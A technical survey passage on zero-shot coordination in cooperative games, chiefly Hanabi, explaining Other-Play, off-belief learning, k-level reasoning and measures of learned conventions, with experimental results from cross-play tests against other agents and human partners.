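Symmetries explain why many conventions have equally good alternatives, but some arbitrary conventions don't break any symmetry. A convention breaks a symmetry if applying the relabelling to the policy changes it. Suppose a red hint means "play your first card" and a blue hint means "play your second". Swapping red and blue yields a different policy, so this convention breaks a symmetry. If a hint of any colour instead means "play your fifth card", swapping colours changes nothing, yet the convention is still arbitrary because the hint could equally have pointed to another card. Hu and colleagues found this fifth-card convention in an agent they had trained with Other-Play, using permutations of the colours as the game's symmetries.

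The clash between Anna's and Ben's agents over whether a colour hint means "keep" or "play" is also of this kind. No permutation of the colours turns one convention into the other. Swapping the roles of colours and ranks is not a symmetry of Hanabi, because the ranks have a fixed order and some ranks have more cards than others.

Rival conventions need not be equally good. Relabelling a convention preserves its score exactly, but in Ma and colleagues' hinting game, agents that matched similar cards scored 0.82 with their training partners, while those that matched dissimilar cards scored 0.72. Self-play can settle on the weaker convention because neither player gains by switching alone. Ties between equally good policies therefore explain only part of the incompatibility between runs.

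*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the notion of symmetry to cover more of these cases. It considers relabellings that preserve the expected score of policies, even if they change the rules of the game. This larger class includes the ordinary symmetries, and agents trained to respect it cooperated significantly better with agents they had not trained with. However, the search for such relabellings covers only one-to-one exchanges of actions and observations, and its success depends heavily on the policies used to learn them. Agents that fully respect a game's ordinary symmetries may still fail to agree. Treutlein and colleagues show that several incompatible policies can be equally good by the standard that Other-Play uses.

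## What does Other-Play remove, and which conventions survive it?

In self-play, a network trains with a copy of itself, which breaks every symmetry the same way it does. Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to remove that advantage. The network still trains with this copy, but Other-Play relabels the game's interchangeable elements for the copy. Signals that depend on an arbitrary choice of label then fail during training, so the network learns not to use them.

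### The objective

Let Φ be the set of a game's symmetries. In the lever game, Φ contains every reordering of the nine levers that pay 1.0. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 permutations of the five colours. Other-Play looks for

π* = arg max E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²))

where E_φ is the average over all relabellings φ in Φ, with equal weight on each. Without the φ, this would be the self-play objective.

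A policy that always pulls the same 1.0 lever scores only 0.11 by this objective, because its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a policy that always pulls it scores 0.9. If a policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and divides the rest among the other nine in any way at all, its score is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

which is highest at q = 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, Other-Play agents settled on this lever in training and earned 0.9 with strangers too. The formula doesn't guarantee that training will get there, since two players who never pull the 0.9 lever cannot gain if only one of them switches to it.

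The objective relabels only the second player, but relabelling both players independently gives the same score. Hu and colleagues prove this in two steps. Applying one relabelling φ₁ to both players changes nothing, so

J(π¹, φ₂(π²)) = J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ₂(π²))

This holds for every φ₁ and therefore also on average. Next, as φ₂ runs through all of Φ, the combination φ₁φ₂ also runs through all of Φ, only in a different order. The second player's relabelling is therefore as random as before and independent of φ₁, which gives

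E J(π¹, φ₂(π²)) = E J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))

The right-hand side describes two players who each pick a random relabelling before the game and use that version of the policy throughout. Two designers who agree on a training method but share no names for levers or colours are in this position, because the method is equally likely to give each of them π or any φ(π). Hu and colleagues concluded that the designers could not agree on a better method than Other-Play. Their argument assumes that the objective has only one best policy, apart from relabellings.

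### Random colours in Hanabi

In practice, Other-Play changes the game rather than the learning algorithm, so it works on top of any self-play algorithm. At the start of each training game, the program draws a separate colour permutation for each agent and applies it to everything that agent sees and every hint it gives. One network can still control both agents. But the designer must know the game's symmetries beforehand.

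Suppose Anna's permutation shows her green as blue, while Ben's shows him green as yellow. Anna sees a blue 2 in Ben's hand and a blue 1 on the table, and she names blue. Ben is told that his first card is yellow, and he sees a yellow 1 on the table. He has the same grounded information as he would without the permutations, because the card and the stack changed color names together. But if they used a code in which blue means "discard" and yellow means "play", Ben would read Anna's "discard" as "play". Over many games with different permutations, such a code carries no information, so training does not reinforce it.

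Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, the self-play method whose agents had failed badly with one another, and to the version of SAD with the auxiliary task of predicting whether cards are playable. They again trained twelve models of each kind.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
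| **SAD with auxiliary task** | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play alone closed about 60% of the gap between SAD's self-play and cross-play scores, and it barely lowered the self-play score. The agents therefore didn't need colour-specific codes to play nearly perfectly in self-play. Self-play had produced those codes because nothing in training discouraged them.

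With Other-Play, a gap of more than eight points remained between self-play and cross-play scores. Part of it comes from one model, which must have averaged about 0.5 points with the other eleven for the two cross-play columns to agree. With the auxiliary task added, the worst model averaged about 20. Network size also mattered. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across seeds, but Hu and colleagues saw different strategies emerge as the networks grew more complicated. The worst partner of their best SAD agent with Other-Play used a convention in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card".

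The benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. *Expected Return Symmetries* used a different algorithm and five agents per method in its Hanabi experiments. There, Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations raised the cross-play score only from 4.02 to 8.61, closing less than a quarter of the gap to self-play. Broken colour symmetries evidently account for much more of the failure in some populations of agents than in others.

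### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and with no information about either. To reduce the influence of luck, two different people played each deck, one with each bot.

People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot, but they kept the points for cards already placed. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

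The self-play bot was the published model that lost only three points with agents from other seeds. Its cross-play score of 20.99 was about one point below the average for the Other-Play models with the auxiliary task, yet people scored 6.6 points fewer with it than with the Other-Play bot, a difference that cross-play between seeds hardly predicted. The researchers found the colour hints of their Other-Play agents unusual but easy to follow. Such a hint typically meant that the partner should save a card, or added to the information a rank hint would give. But the two bots came from separate projects with somewhat different training set-ups, so the test does not isolate the effect of relabelling.

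In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test with a different comparison. They had 29 people each play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that assumes its partner is also running SmartBot. The players did not know which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be the more popular partner.

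Scores with Other-Play and SmartBot did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. When they compared the two directly, they said they trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Only their ratings of mental workload showed no clear difference, and comments suggest that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

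Even the three players who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 players who rated themselves most experienced judged Other-Play more harshly than the other ten did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same.

These results don't contradict the earlier test, which compared Other-Play with a self-play bot. Siu and colleagues criticised that test for using only two shuffles of the deck, which is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' account of 20 comparisons by deck. Siu and colleagues think the dislike arises because Other-Play prepares an agent for partners who also trained to play with strangers. Human players usually learn Hanabi by agreeing on conventions before a game and discussing it afterwards.

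SmartBot assumes that its partner plays the way it does, which is wrong whenever the partner is a person. It had scored zero with Bard and colleagues' actor-critic agents, yet people did about as well with it as with an agent built for unfamiliar partners. An agent can therefore rely heavily on a model of its own play and still play well with a partner whose habits are similar enough.

### The habit of hinting ranks

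Permuting colours does not change ranks, so a convention that uses rank hints works as well under Other-Play as under self-play. In Hanabi, Other-Play runs consistently converge on such a convention. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner has just drawn the red 3. The agent names rank 3, and the partner plays the card, although the hint did not reveal its colour.

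The agent could have named red instead, and a partner with the corresponding convention would have played the same card. Cui and colleagues used one such partner, Color Bot, which had received extra reward for colour hints early in training. They called an ordinary Other-Play agent Rank Bot. A third partner, Clone Bot, learned to imitate human moves from 208,974 games on the website Board Game Arena.

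*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu et al.) reports how new Other-Play agents, also trained on the auxiliary task, did with each of these partners.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Own copy** | 24.14 |
| **Agents from other Other-Play runs** | 21.77 |
| **Rank Bot** | 22.81 |
| **Clone Bot** | 8.55 |
| **Color Bot** | 4.05 |

The score with Rank Bot is high because Rank Bot is one of the same five training runs, picked at random, so it adds little to the ordinary cross-play score. With Color Bot, the agents lost 20 points, nearly as many as SAD agents lose with one another. A test across seeds would have shown a gap of only 2.4 points because the runs depend on the same habit, and pairing them cannot expose it, as with the Rainbow agents described earlier.

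The 8.55 points with Clone Bot are well above the 0.83 that the older SAD agents scored, but well below the 15.75 that Hu and colleagues' human players averaged. The human scores are not directly comparable, because the later paper counts a game as zero if the team loses all its lives, and because a person can adjust to an unfamiliar partner in ways that Clone Bot, which imitates past games, may not.

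A small gap between Other-Play seeds doesn't show that the agents have stopped using information about their own policy. Each agent still trains with its own policy as a partner, but with the colours renamed. Because the names change from game to game, the network cannot use information about how its policy breaks the colour symmetry. It can still use everything about the policy that stays the same under every permutation, including what a rank hint means, which cards the agent tends to save and when it discards. Training fits the agent's responses to these habits, just as self-play does.

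Changing only the colour names in training raised SAD agents' cross-play scores by nearly 13 points per game, so colour-specific choices must have contributed heavily to their failures. The gain is not an exact measure of the points lost to colour codes, because removing those codes can also change which other habits the agents learn.

### Several best policies

Treutlein and colleagues showed that Other-Play can fail because its objective may have several best policies that don't work together. In their example, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Each player sees which lever the other pulled in the first round before choosing again.

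The players can only guess in the first round, and they match half the time. If they match, both can then repeat their choice, or both can switch to the other lever. Swapping the names of the levers doesn't change what it means to repeat or switch, so Other-Play has no effect on this choice. After a mismatch, the players have to guess again. If both repeat or both switch, they mismatch again, and neither can be the one who always switches, because Treutlein and colleagues treat the players as interchangeable.

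Either policy averages 0.5 points when paired with a copy of itself. The first round contributes zero on average, and half the time the players are certain to score a point in the second. When a player who repeats is paired with one who switches, they lose a point instead, and the average is −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies on the Other-Play objective and found both habits equally often. Independently trained policies paired at random therefore average zero, no better than pulling levers at random.

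A third lever would remove the problem. After a match, repeating is the only choice that stands out, because the two unused levers are interchangeable. After a mismatch, the lever neither player pulled stands out. The players match with probability 1/3 in the first round and with certainty in the second. So small details of a game can determine whether Other-Play has a unique answer.

Treutlein and colleagues suggested that the eight-point gap that Other-Play leaves in Hanabi might have this cause rather than imperfect training. The fifth-card convention fits their suggestion because it breaks no colour symmetry. Nobody has shown how much of the gap comes from such choices.

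Treutlein and colleagues also worked out a remedy, Other-Play with tie-breaking, and proved that it is optimal if designers can share an algorithm but no labels. The designers agree on a function that assigns each policy a value that doesn't depend on how the levers are named. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest value. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with random but agreed weights. Its input was records of games in which the first lever anyone pulled was always called 0 and the next new lever 1, so that labels made no difference. When each designer chose among up to 32 policies, cross-play came close to the best possible score.

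Treutlein and colleagues then rejected tie-breaking as a solution to zero-shot coordination, because designers who agree on an arbitrary ranking of policies have indirectly agreed on an arbitrary convention. A natural preference for simpler policies might justify repeating over switching, but some games have no such reason to prefer one policy. In a variant with three rounds, only one player has a task in the last round, which makes the players distinguishable. Under the best Other-Play policies, one designated player changes levers after a mismatch in the first round. The choice of player is arbitrary, and Treutlein and colleagues thought it more sensible for both to randomise. Tie-breaking cannot select that policy, because Other-Play never learns it.

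They concluded that the problem should be restated so that designers can share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code, and acknowledged that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Wolski and colleagues' experiment, which paired agents from eleven implementations of Other-Play, comes closer to this standard than a test across seeds does.

In other games, Other-Play leaves players nothing to coordinate on. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), two players must pick the same card out of five without communicating. Other-Play shuffles both colours and positions, so "always pick green" and "always pick the leftmost" are useless, and the players match one time in five. Benintendi and colleagues improved on this by letting each network see which part of the scene its partner was attending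 to. The players could then settle on a card during the game without relying on a habit from training.

### A wider range of training partners

Other-Play prepares an agent only for relabelled copies of itself, so a natural extension is to train with more varied partners. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) gives one of two networks a random number at the start of each game and rewards the pair when the second network can infer the number from how the first one plays. The first network therefore learns many distinct styles, all of which must still score well. The second learns to work with them, and it is the only one that plays in the tests.

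Lucas and Allen had 128 Hanabi agents from nine training methods play with one another. Adding Other-Play to SAD with the auxiliary task raised cross-play within the method from 17.7 to 22.1, but the average with agents from other methods stayed at 13.1. With agents from the three methods not designed for play with unfamiliar partners, the average fell from 5.9 to 5.6. Other-Play helped plain SAD agents more, raising their average with other methods from 7.3 to 12.2. Any-Play with the auxiliary task averaged 14.2 with other methods and 7.4 with those same three, but its self-play score dropped by about 1.6 points. These gains are modest, and the averages depend on the pool of agents, most of which derive from the same few algorithms.

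*Expected Return Symmetries* keeps Other-Play's objective but replaces Φ with learned relabellings. Each agent trains six self-play policies and freezes them. It then swaps two actions and trains a small network to relabel observations so that the frozen policies still score well. After trying 64 swaps, it keeps the eleven relabellings that best preserve the score and uses them for Other-Play. These relabellings can swap moves that aren't equivalent under the rules, so the training partners differ from the agent in more than how they label colours.

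In Hanabi, the cross-play score was 21.64 with the learned relabellings and 8.61 with the colour permutations, while self-play stayed at 23.74. The method still fails in the two-round game with two levers, where no relabelling of the kind it searches for turns "repeat" into "switch". In the cooking game OvercookedV2, it raised cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8, while self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap there narrowed mostly because agents played worse with their own copies.

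## How well can an agent play without inferring meaning from its partner's habits?

Other-Play changes an agent's training partner, but the agent still learns what moves mean from that partner's habits. Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning to keep such inferences out of training. They wanted an agent that plays as well as possible, and expects its partner to do the same, without assuming that the two share any convention.

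The method uses a policy π₀, which the designer chooses beforehand, and a policy π₁, which training produces. On each turn, the agent interprets all past moves as if π₀ had made them, and expects π₁ to make all future moves. In self-play, agents use one policy for both purposes. Ben uses the policy he shares with Anna to work out what her hint implies about his hand and to predict what she will do next.

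### One policy for the past, another for the future

Hu and colleagues express this idea as a *counterfactual value function*. Player i has observed the history τⁱ, and τ again stands for a full history, hidden cards included. The value of the player's situation is

V(π₀→π₁)(τⁱ) = Σ_τ B_π₀(τ | τⁱ) × V_π₁(τ)

B_π₀ is the belief the player would hold if π₀ had produced the moves so far. V_π₁(τ) is the score the team can expect from τ onward if everyone follows π₁. The function is counterfactual because π₀ did not make those moves.

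The agent calculates the value of each possible action in the same way. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's value and T is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, it nearly always takes the best action, and if several actions tie for best, it chooses among them with equal probability.

Suppose π₀ picks moves at random. If Ben reads Anna's hint as a random move, he learns only that his card is green. Hu and colleagues proved that the same is true for any π₀ that ignores private information, and that π₁ then approaches the best possible grounded policy as T approaches zero.

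A grounded agent draws no conclusions from its partner's choice of hint, but it still gives hints to inform its partner. Anna can tell Ben which of his cards are green and, on a later turn, which are 2s. Ben then knows he holds the green 2 and plays it. Anna uses two hint tokens only because she expects Ben to act on what he knows, and this expectation comes from the policy she is learning.

The agent's own policy therefore no longer affects how it interprets past moves, but the agent still uses that policy to predict future ones. These predictions are safer to rely on than a private code, because nearly any competent partner will play a card that it knows is playable.

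Hu and colleagues note that self-play agents given the grounded belief as an extra input would still develop conventions. The agents' scores would come from games in which the partner's habits carry information, so training would reward them for using that information.

### Training on imagined hands

The most direct way to train π₁ would be to let everyone play π₀ up to some turn and π₁ afterwards. But random players soon lose all their lives and rarely reach the positions that a good team meets. Hu and colleagues used *fictitious transitions* instead. In Hanabi, the procedure is as follows:

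1. Copies of π₀ play many games. A separate network, the belief model, learns from these games to predict a player's hand from what that player has observed.
2. Agents then play games with the current version of π₁. On his turn, Ben chooses an action.
3. The belief model draws a hand that Ben could plausibly hold if π₀ had made all the moves so far. The program creates a copy of the game in which he holds that hand.
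4. The program carries out Ben's action in the copy. Anna, who sees the imagined hand, replies with the move that π₁ recommends.
5. The program adds the points from these two moves to the network's estimate of what the position is worth on Ben's next turn. Training moves the value of Ben's action towards this total.
6. The real game continues, with the same action applied to Ben's real hand.

Suppose Anna's agent happens to start naming colours only when the card is playable. In the real games, Ben would succeed every time he played a card after a colour hint, and self-play would reinforce the habit. In the imagined games, his green card is the green 2 only two times in nine, so playing it usually loses a life. Training therefore never rewards Ben for picking up the habit, and Anna gains nothing by keeping it.

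The procedure requires a simulator that the program can set to any chosen hand, which Cui and colleagues count as a limitation. It also depends on the belief model. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Off-Team Learning* that this model suffers from covariate shift, meaning that the program uses it in situations that differ from those it learned from, because it learns from games played by π₀ but has to supply hands for games played by π₁.

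### Why separate runs should agree

Hu and colleagues proved that π₀ and the temperature uniquely determine π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last move, the value of each action depends only on the rules and the belief under π₀. Both are fixed in advance, so only one policy is possible for that move. On the move before, the value depends on the rules, the belief and the policy for the last move, which are all now fixed. The same argument applies to each earlier move, back to the first.

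The same argument fails for self-play because the belief depends on the policy the agent is still learning. The best last move depends on what earlier moves meant, and the best earlier moves depend on how the partner will respond to them, so neither can be calculated first.

The proof applies to games of limited length in which players take turns. If two players act simultaneously in a single-round game, there is no past to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering simultaneous moves while hiding each from the other player. The player who moves second then assumes that π₀ chose the first move. The resulting policy may depend on the order.

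The lever game shows that the unique policy found by off-belief learning can be a poor one. If Bob moves second and assumes that Alice pulled a lever at random, each of the nine levers worth 1.0 has a slightly higher expected score than the one worth 0.9. At a low temperature, he therefore picks at random among the nine. Alice expects this and does the same, so they match one time in nine. They score 0.11 with both copies and strangers, whereas Other-Play agents score 0.9 with both. Off-belief learning removes the cross-play gap here only by lowering self-play scores to the cross-play level.

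Training only approximates the policy in the proof, so separate runs can still differ. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play tolerates variations in its code, but they note that nobody has yet run the corresponding test for off-belief learning.

### The contrast with k-level reasoning

*K-level reasoning*, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also starts from a random policy. A level-1 agent learns the best response to a random partner, a level-2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Each agent therefore uses the policy one level below its own to interpret its partner's past moves and predict future ones. A level-1 agent is very weak at cooperation because it gains little by informing a partner who will move at random.

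The cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, illustrates the difference. Suppose Alice expects Bob to choose at random between guessing "cat", guessing "dog" and quitting. His move then earns an average of (10 − 10 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.17 points, whatever he knows. Alice therefore expects 0.17 points from using the light and 0.17 − 5 = −4.83 from removing the barrier, so she ends the game, which earns 1 point.

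With off-belief learning, Bob assumes Alice used the light at random, so he considers a cat and a dog equally likely and quits for 0.5 points. If she removes the barrier, he names the pet he sees. Alice knows he will do this, so she expects 5 points from removing the barrier and only 0.5 from using the light.

Hu and colleagues found that level-1 off-belief learning scored +5 in both self-play and cross-play. As an example of the older approach, they used cognitive hierarchies, which are similar to k-level reasoning except that each level responds to a mixture of the levels below. The level-1 cognitive-hierarchy agents ended the game, and at higher levels different runs went straight to incompatible codes for the light.

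Off-belief learning can be repeated at higher levels, with level 2 using the finished level-1 policy as its π₀, level 3 using the level-2 policy, and so on. In the cat-and-dog game, the higher-level policies began to differ between runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to positions that seldom occur, where small errors grow from level to level. Level-1 agents almost never use the light, so agents at the next level have little evidence of what it means. Bob will guess rather than quit once he considers one pet more than 52.5% likely, so a slight error in his belief can start a code.

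K-level reasoning works better in Hanabi than results from the small game suggest. Cui and colleagues trained five levels one after another. The level-1 agents averaged only 3.64 points in self-play, while level 5 reached 16.97 in self-play and 17.17 in cross-play. Level-5 agents scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent they had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They had learned their training partner's habits, much as self-play agents learn their own.

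When Cui and colleagues trained all five levels at the same time, level 5 reached 22.29 in self-play and 22.14 in cross-play. Each agent practised with a partner that was still changing. That partner's moves are less predictable on average and reveal less about what it sees, so the agent has to rely more on grounded information. To check this, they trained belief models on level-1 agents and found that predictions were less accurate for a mixture of versions from different points in training than for the final version.

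They then added an agent that trained with the whole hierarchy. It scored 23.40 in self-play and 23.29 in cross-play, close to the best results of off-belief learning. It did not need a simulator that can start from an imagined hand.

### What conventions are worth in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained agents at four levels of off-belief learning in two-player Hanabi, with five runs per level. They tested the agents with their own copies, with agents from other runs, and with the three bots from the Other-Play comparison. Color Bot signals playable cards mainly by colour, Rank Bot signals them mainly by rank, and Clone Bot imitates human games.

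| Level | Self-play | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 10.83 | 13.56 |
| **2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 15.99 | 16.03 |
| **3** | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 | 15.61 | 16.54 |
| **4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.76 |

Level-1 agents score nearly 21 out of 25 while reading hints literally. When they play a card, they know both its colour and its rank more than 60% of the time. In about another 28% of plays they know only the rank, but Hu and colleagues inspected these plays and found that the cards were safe to play whatever their colour. Literal play uses up hint tokens quickly, so late in the game level-1 agents sometimes risk playing a card they know nothing about, as long as the team has lives to spare.

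Level 4 scores 3.2 points more than level 1 in self-play, which is over three quarters of the gap between level 1 and a perfect score. This is a rough estimate of how much a team can gain from shared conventions. The true gain may be somewhat lower, since a better-trained grounded agent might score more than level 1's 20.92.

Self-play agents trained with SAD gained 3 points over level 1 from their private conventions when they played with their own copies, but scored 18 points less with agents from other runs.

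Level 4 keeps the gain without the loss because its conventions develop from level 1's behaviour, which is nearly the same in every run. To help a partner identify a playable card, a level-1 agent usually has to name both its colour and its rank. It first names whichever is more likely, given what both players can see, to let the partner know it has a playable card. The order of the hints therefore depends on the situation, and the belief model for level 2 learns this pattern. Level-2 agents act on it, level 3 builds on their behaviour, and the habits become stronger and more nuanced with each level.

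As with the Rainbow agents, cross-play between runs misses the habits that all runs share, so the small cross-play gap at level 4 does not show that the agents have few habits of their own. Level 4 agents lose nearly ten points with Rank Bot, and the higher levels play worse with Rank Bot than level 2 does, even though they continue to improve with Color Bot.

A level-4 agent interprets these conventions by treating past moves as if a level-3 agent had made them. It uses its own policy only to predict future moves. The two policies are probably similar, but off-belief learning shows that an agent can rely on conventions without assuming that its partner's past moves came from its own policy.

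Off-belief learning's advantage over Other-Play is larger with three players. When all three agents come from different runs, level 4 averages 23.02 points and Other-Play averages 17.36. Forkel and colleagues later found that ordinary self-play with a single changed setting outperforms off-belief learning in two-player cross-play.

### The convention gap

Average scores show how much conventions are worth over a whole game, but not which plays depend on them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a measure that works on individual plays. For every card that a player plays, they compute the exact probability that the play will fail, based only on the content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare these predictions with what happened:

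convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

The calculation represents a *literal observer*, who uses every hint the player has received. A hint that points out one card also rules out possibilities for the others, so the observer considers all possible hands together. Ben's green card is playable with probability 2/9, so the observer predicts that playing it will fail with probability 7/9, or about 78%. If players with a "green means play" convention made 100 such plays and none failed, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be about 78 percentage points.

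Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 1,000 self-play games at each level of off-belief learning, including a fifth level that Hu and colleagues had released but not reported on. They also analysed 425 games between people on the website hanab.live.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| **Level 2** | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
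| **Level 3** | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| **Level 4** | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| **Level 5** | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| **Human pairs** | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

From level 2 upwards, agents play cards with increasingly high predicted failure rates, but the actual rate stays between 2% and 3%, so higher levels don't lose more lives. For level-1 agents from different runs, the gap is +1.22, close to the self-play figure.

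A positive gap shows that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap is zero in the long run if the shuffle is fair, the player knows only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices carry no such information. Anna would meet the last condition if she picked one of Ben's cards at random and named its colour. In two million simulated plays with such partners, the gap was −0.01 points.

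The measure cannot show that the player understood a signal. If Anna tends to hint at playable cards, and Ben follows a fixed rule of playing whatever she points at, his plays will do better than the literal prediction even though he infers nothing about her. This gap reached 15.50 points in simulated pairs of this kind. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, therefore call treating the gap as a sign of convention "an interpretation, not a definition". They consider this interpretation reasonable because the gap rises with each level of off-belief learning, as it should if higher levels use more conventions.

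Level 1 probably has a small positive gap for the same reason as the rule-following Ben. Its hints favour useful cards, which helps even a partner who reads them literally. The random π₀ behind level 1's beliefs is also slightly informative, because the rules allow a player to name only colours and ranks that the partner holds, so the number of possible hints depends on the hand. In simulations by Fukushima and colleagues, partners who chose at random among the allowed hints produced gaps of 0.10 to 0.53 points.

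A small overall gap can also hide larger gaps that cancel out. When level-1 agents play their newest card without any hint about it, their failure rate is 13.9 points higher than the literal observer predicts. Their partner usually points out playable cards, so the lack of a hint is probably evidence that the card isn't playable, but level-1 agents don't take that into account.

### Where people and agents use conventions

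The human players belong to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so their gap reflects taught play rather than typical play. The gap is also a poor indicator of skill, since these players averaged 18.52 points per game and level 5 averaged 24.16. Fukushima and Puphal found a similar gap, +27.62, in 1,858 other games from the same website. Players who appeared together only once, and had played few games in the data, still had a gap of +22.1. People can therefore coordinate at a first meeting if they have already learned the same conventions, whereas level 1 can do so because it uses almost none.

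Plays made immediately after a partner names the card's colour make up 40% of all level-5 plays and account for 75% of level 5's gap. On the literal reading, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. Level-5 agents have in effect learned the rule that Ben's agent followed in the earlier example, that a colour hint means "play". People's plays in this situation have a gap of 40.9 points, close to the level-5 agents' 40.3.

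People and agents differ most in how they use a hint about one card to get a partner to play another. The hanab.live community teaches one such move, called the *finesse*. People played a card that had received no hints immediately after a colour hint about a different card 193 times. The literal observer would have expected 69.6% of these plays to fail, but 5.7% did. Level-5 agents rarely make such plays.

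One explanation Fukushima and Puphal offer is that each level of off-belief learning starts from the literal reading or from the habits of the level below, and no level gives a hint about one card to get another played. Because the method builds one level at a time, it may never reach a convention that works only if both players adopt it at once.

Fukushima and Puphal also paired agents of different levels, which shows how a particular convention causes a cross-play failure. Level-1 agents give colour hints only to inform, but level-5 agents take a colour hint as a signal to play. When level 5 plays a card immediately after a colour hint from level 1, it fails 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% after a hint from a copy of itself. Level 1 rarely fails in the same situation. The pair averages 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself. An agent that avoids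 misreading its partner by taking hints literally can still be misread. Levels 2 to 5 cooperate well in every combination, probably because each level extends the conventions of the one below.

### What happens when agents cannot use a convention

If the gap identifies signals that agents depend on, removing those signals should lower their scores. Fukushima and Puphal tested this on level 5 without retraining it. They grouped plays into detailed situations by the partner's last move, the hints about the card and similar features. Whenever the network's highest-ranked action was a play in a chosen situation, the program blocked it and used the next-ranked one. Each test used the same 1,000 decks as the games without blocking.

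Blocking any frequent play disrupts the game, even if the play isn't part of a convention. As a control, Fukushima and Puphal also blocked plays at random, at the same rate but regardless of the situation. Blocking plays in the situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, while random blocking lowered it by 0.27. The difference of 0.12 points is the effect specific to the convention, and its 95% interval just includes zero.

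Fukushima and Puphal blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap, first one at a time and then all together. The losses from the separate blocks added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together led to a loss of 1.84 points and reduced the gap from 21.3 to 14.3 points. They conclude that agents can make up for one missing signal with another, but lose much more when several are missing.

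The random control supports this conclusion only in part. It never blocked plays as often as the joint block did, so it does not rule out that frequent disruption of any kind lowers the score disproportionately. Better evidence comes from a test in which the program blocked every play made immediately after a colour hint. The score fell by 2.03 points, and the agents made many of the blocked plays one turn later. Plays of cards with an older hint rose from 34% to 66% of all plays, and the gap for such plays nearly tripled. The agents still treated the colour hint as a signal to play, but they acted on it later.

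When level-5 agents could not play any card about which they had received only colour hints, their score fell by 5.77 points to about 18.3, below that of level-1 agents, which hardly use the convention. The level-5 agents still give hints that their partners can no longer act on, and they cannot learn to give more complete ones. The drop therefore measures how heavily these trained networks depend on colour hints, and overstates how much a team would lose if it could retrain without the convention.

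## Is playing with a copy of oneself the cause of the failure?

Self-play agents adapt to a partner that is a copy of themselves and often fail with other partners, but experiments provide evidence against the copy being the cause. If it were, agents that train with copies would generally fail with strangers, and teams of different networks would not. The experiments contradict both predictions. In some games, much of the failure also has little to do with conventions.

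### Copies that cooperate with strangers

Forkel and colleagues kept ordinary self-play and changed how strongly training rewards agents for staying random. The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*. If an agent takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy of its choice is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and log 4 ≈ 1.39 if it chooses among four actions with equal probability. Many training methods add a small multiple of the entropy to the score so that agents keep exploring. The multiplier is the *entropy coefficient*, α.

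In the Hanabi experiments, one network controlled all players, so every agent trained with exact copies of itself. Forkel and colleagues raised α from 0.01 to 0.05, or to 0.08 in the five-player game. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take the most probable action under its policy.

| Players | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|
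| **2** | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| **3** | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| **4** | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| **5** | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

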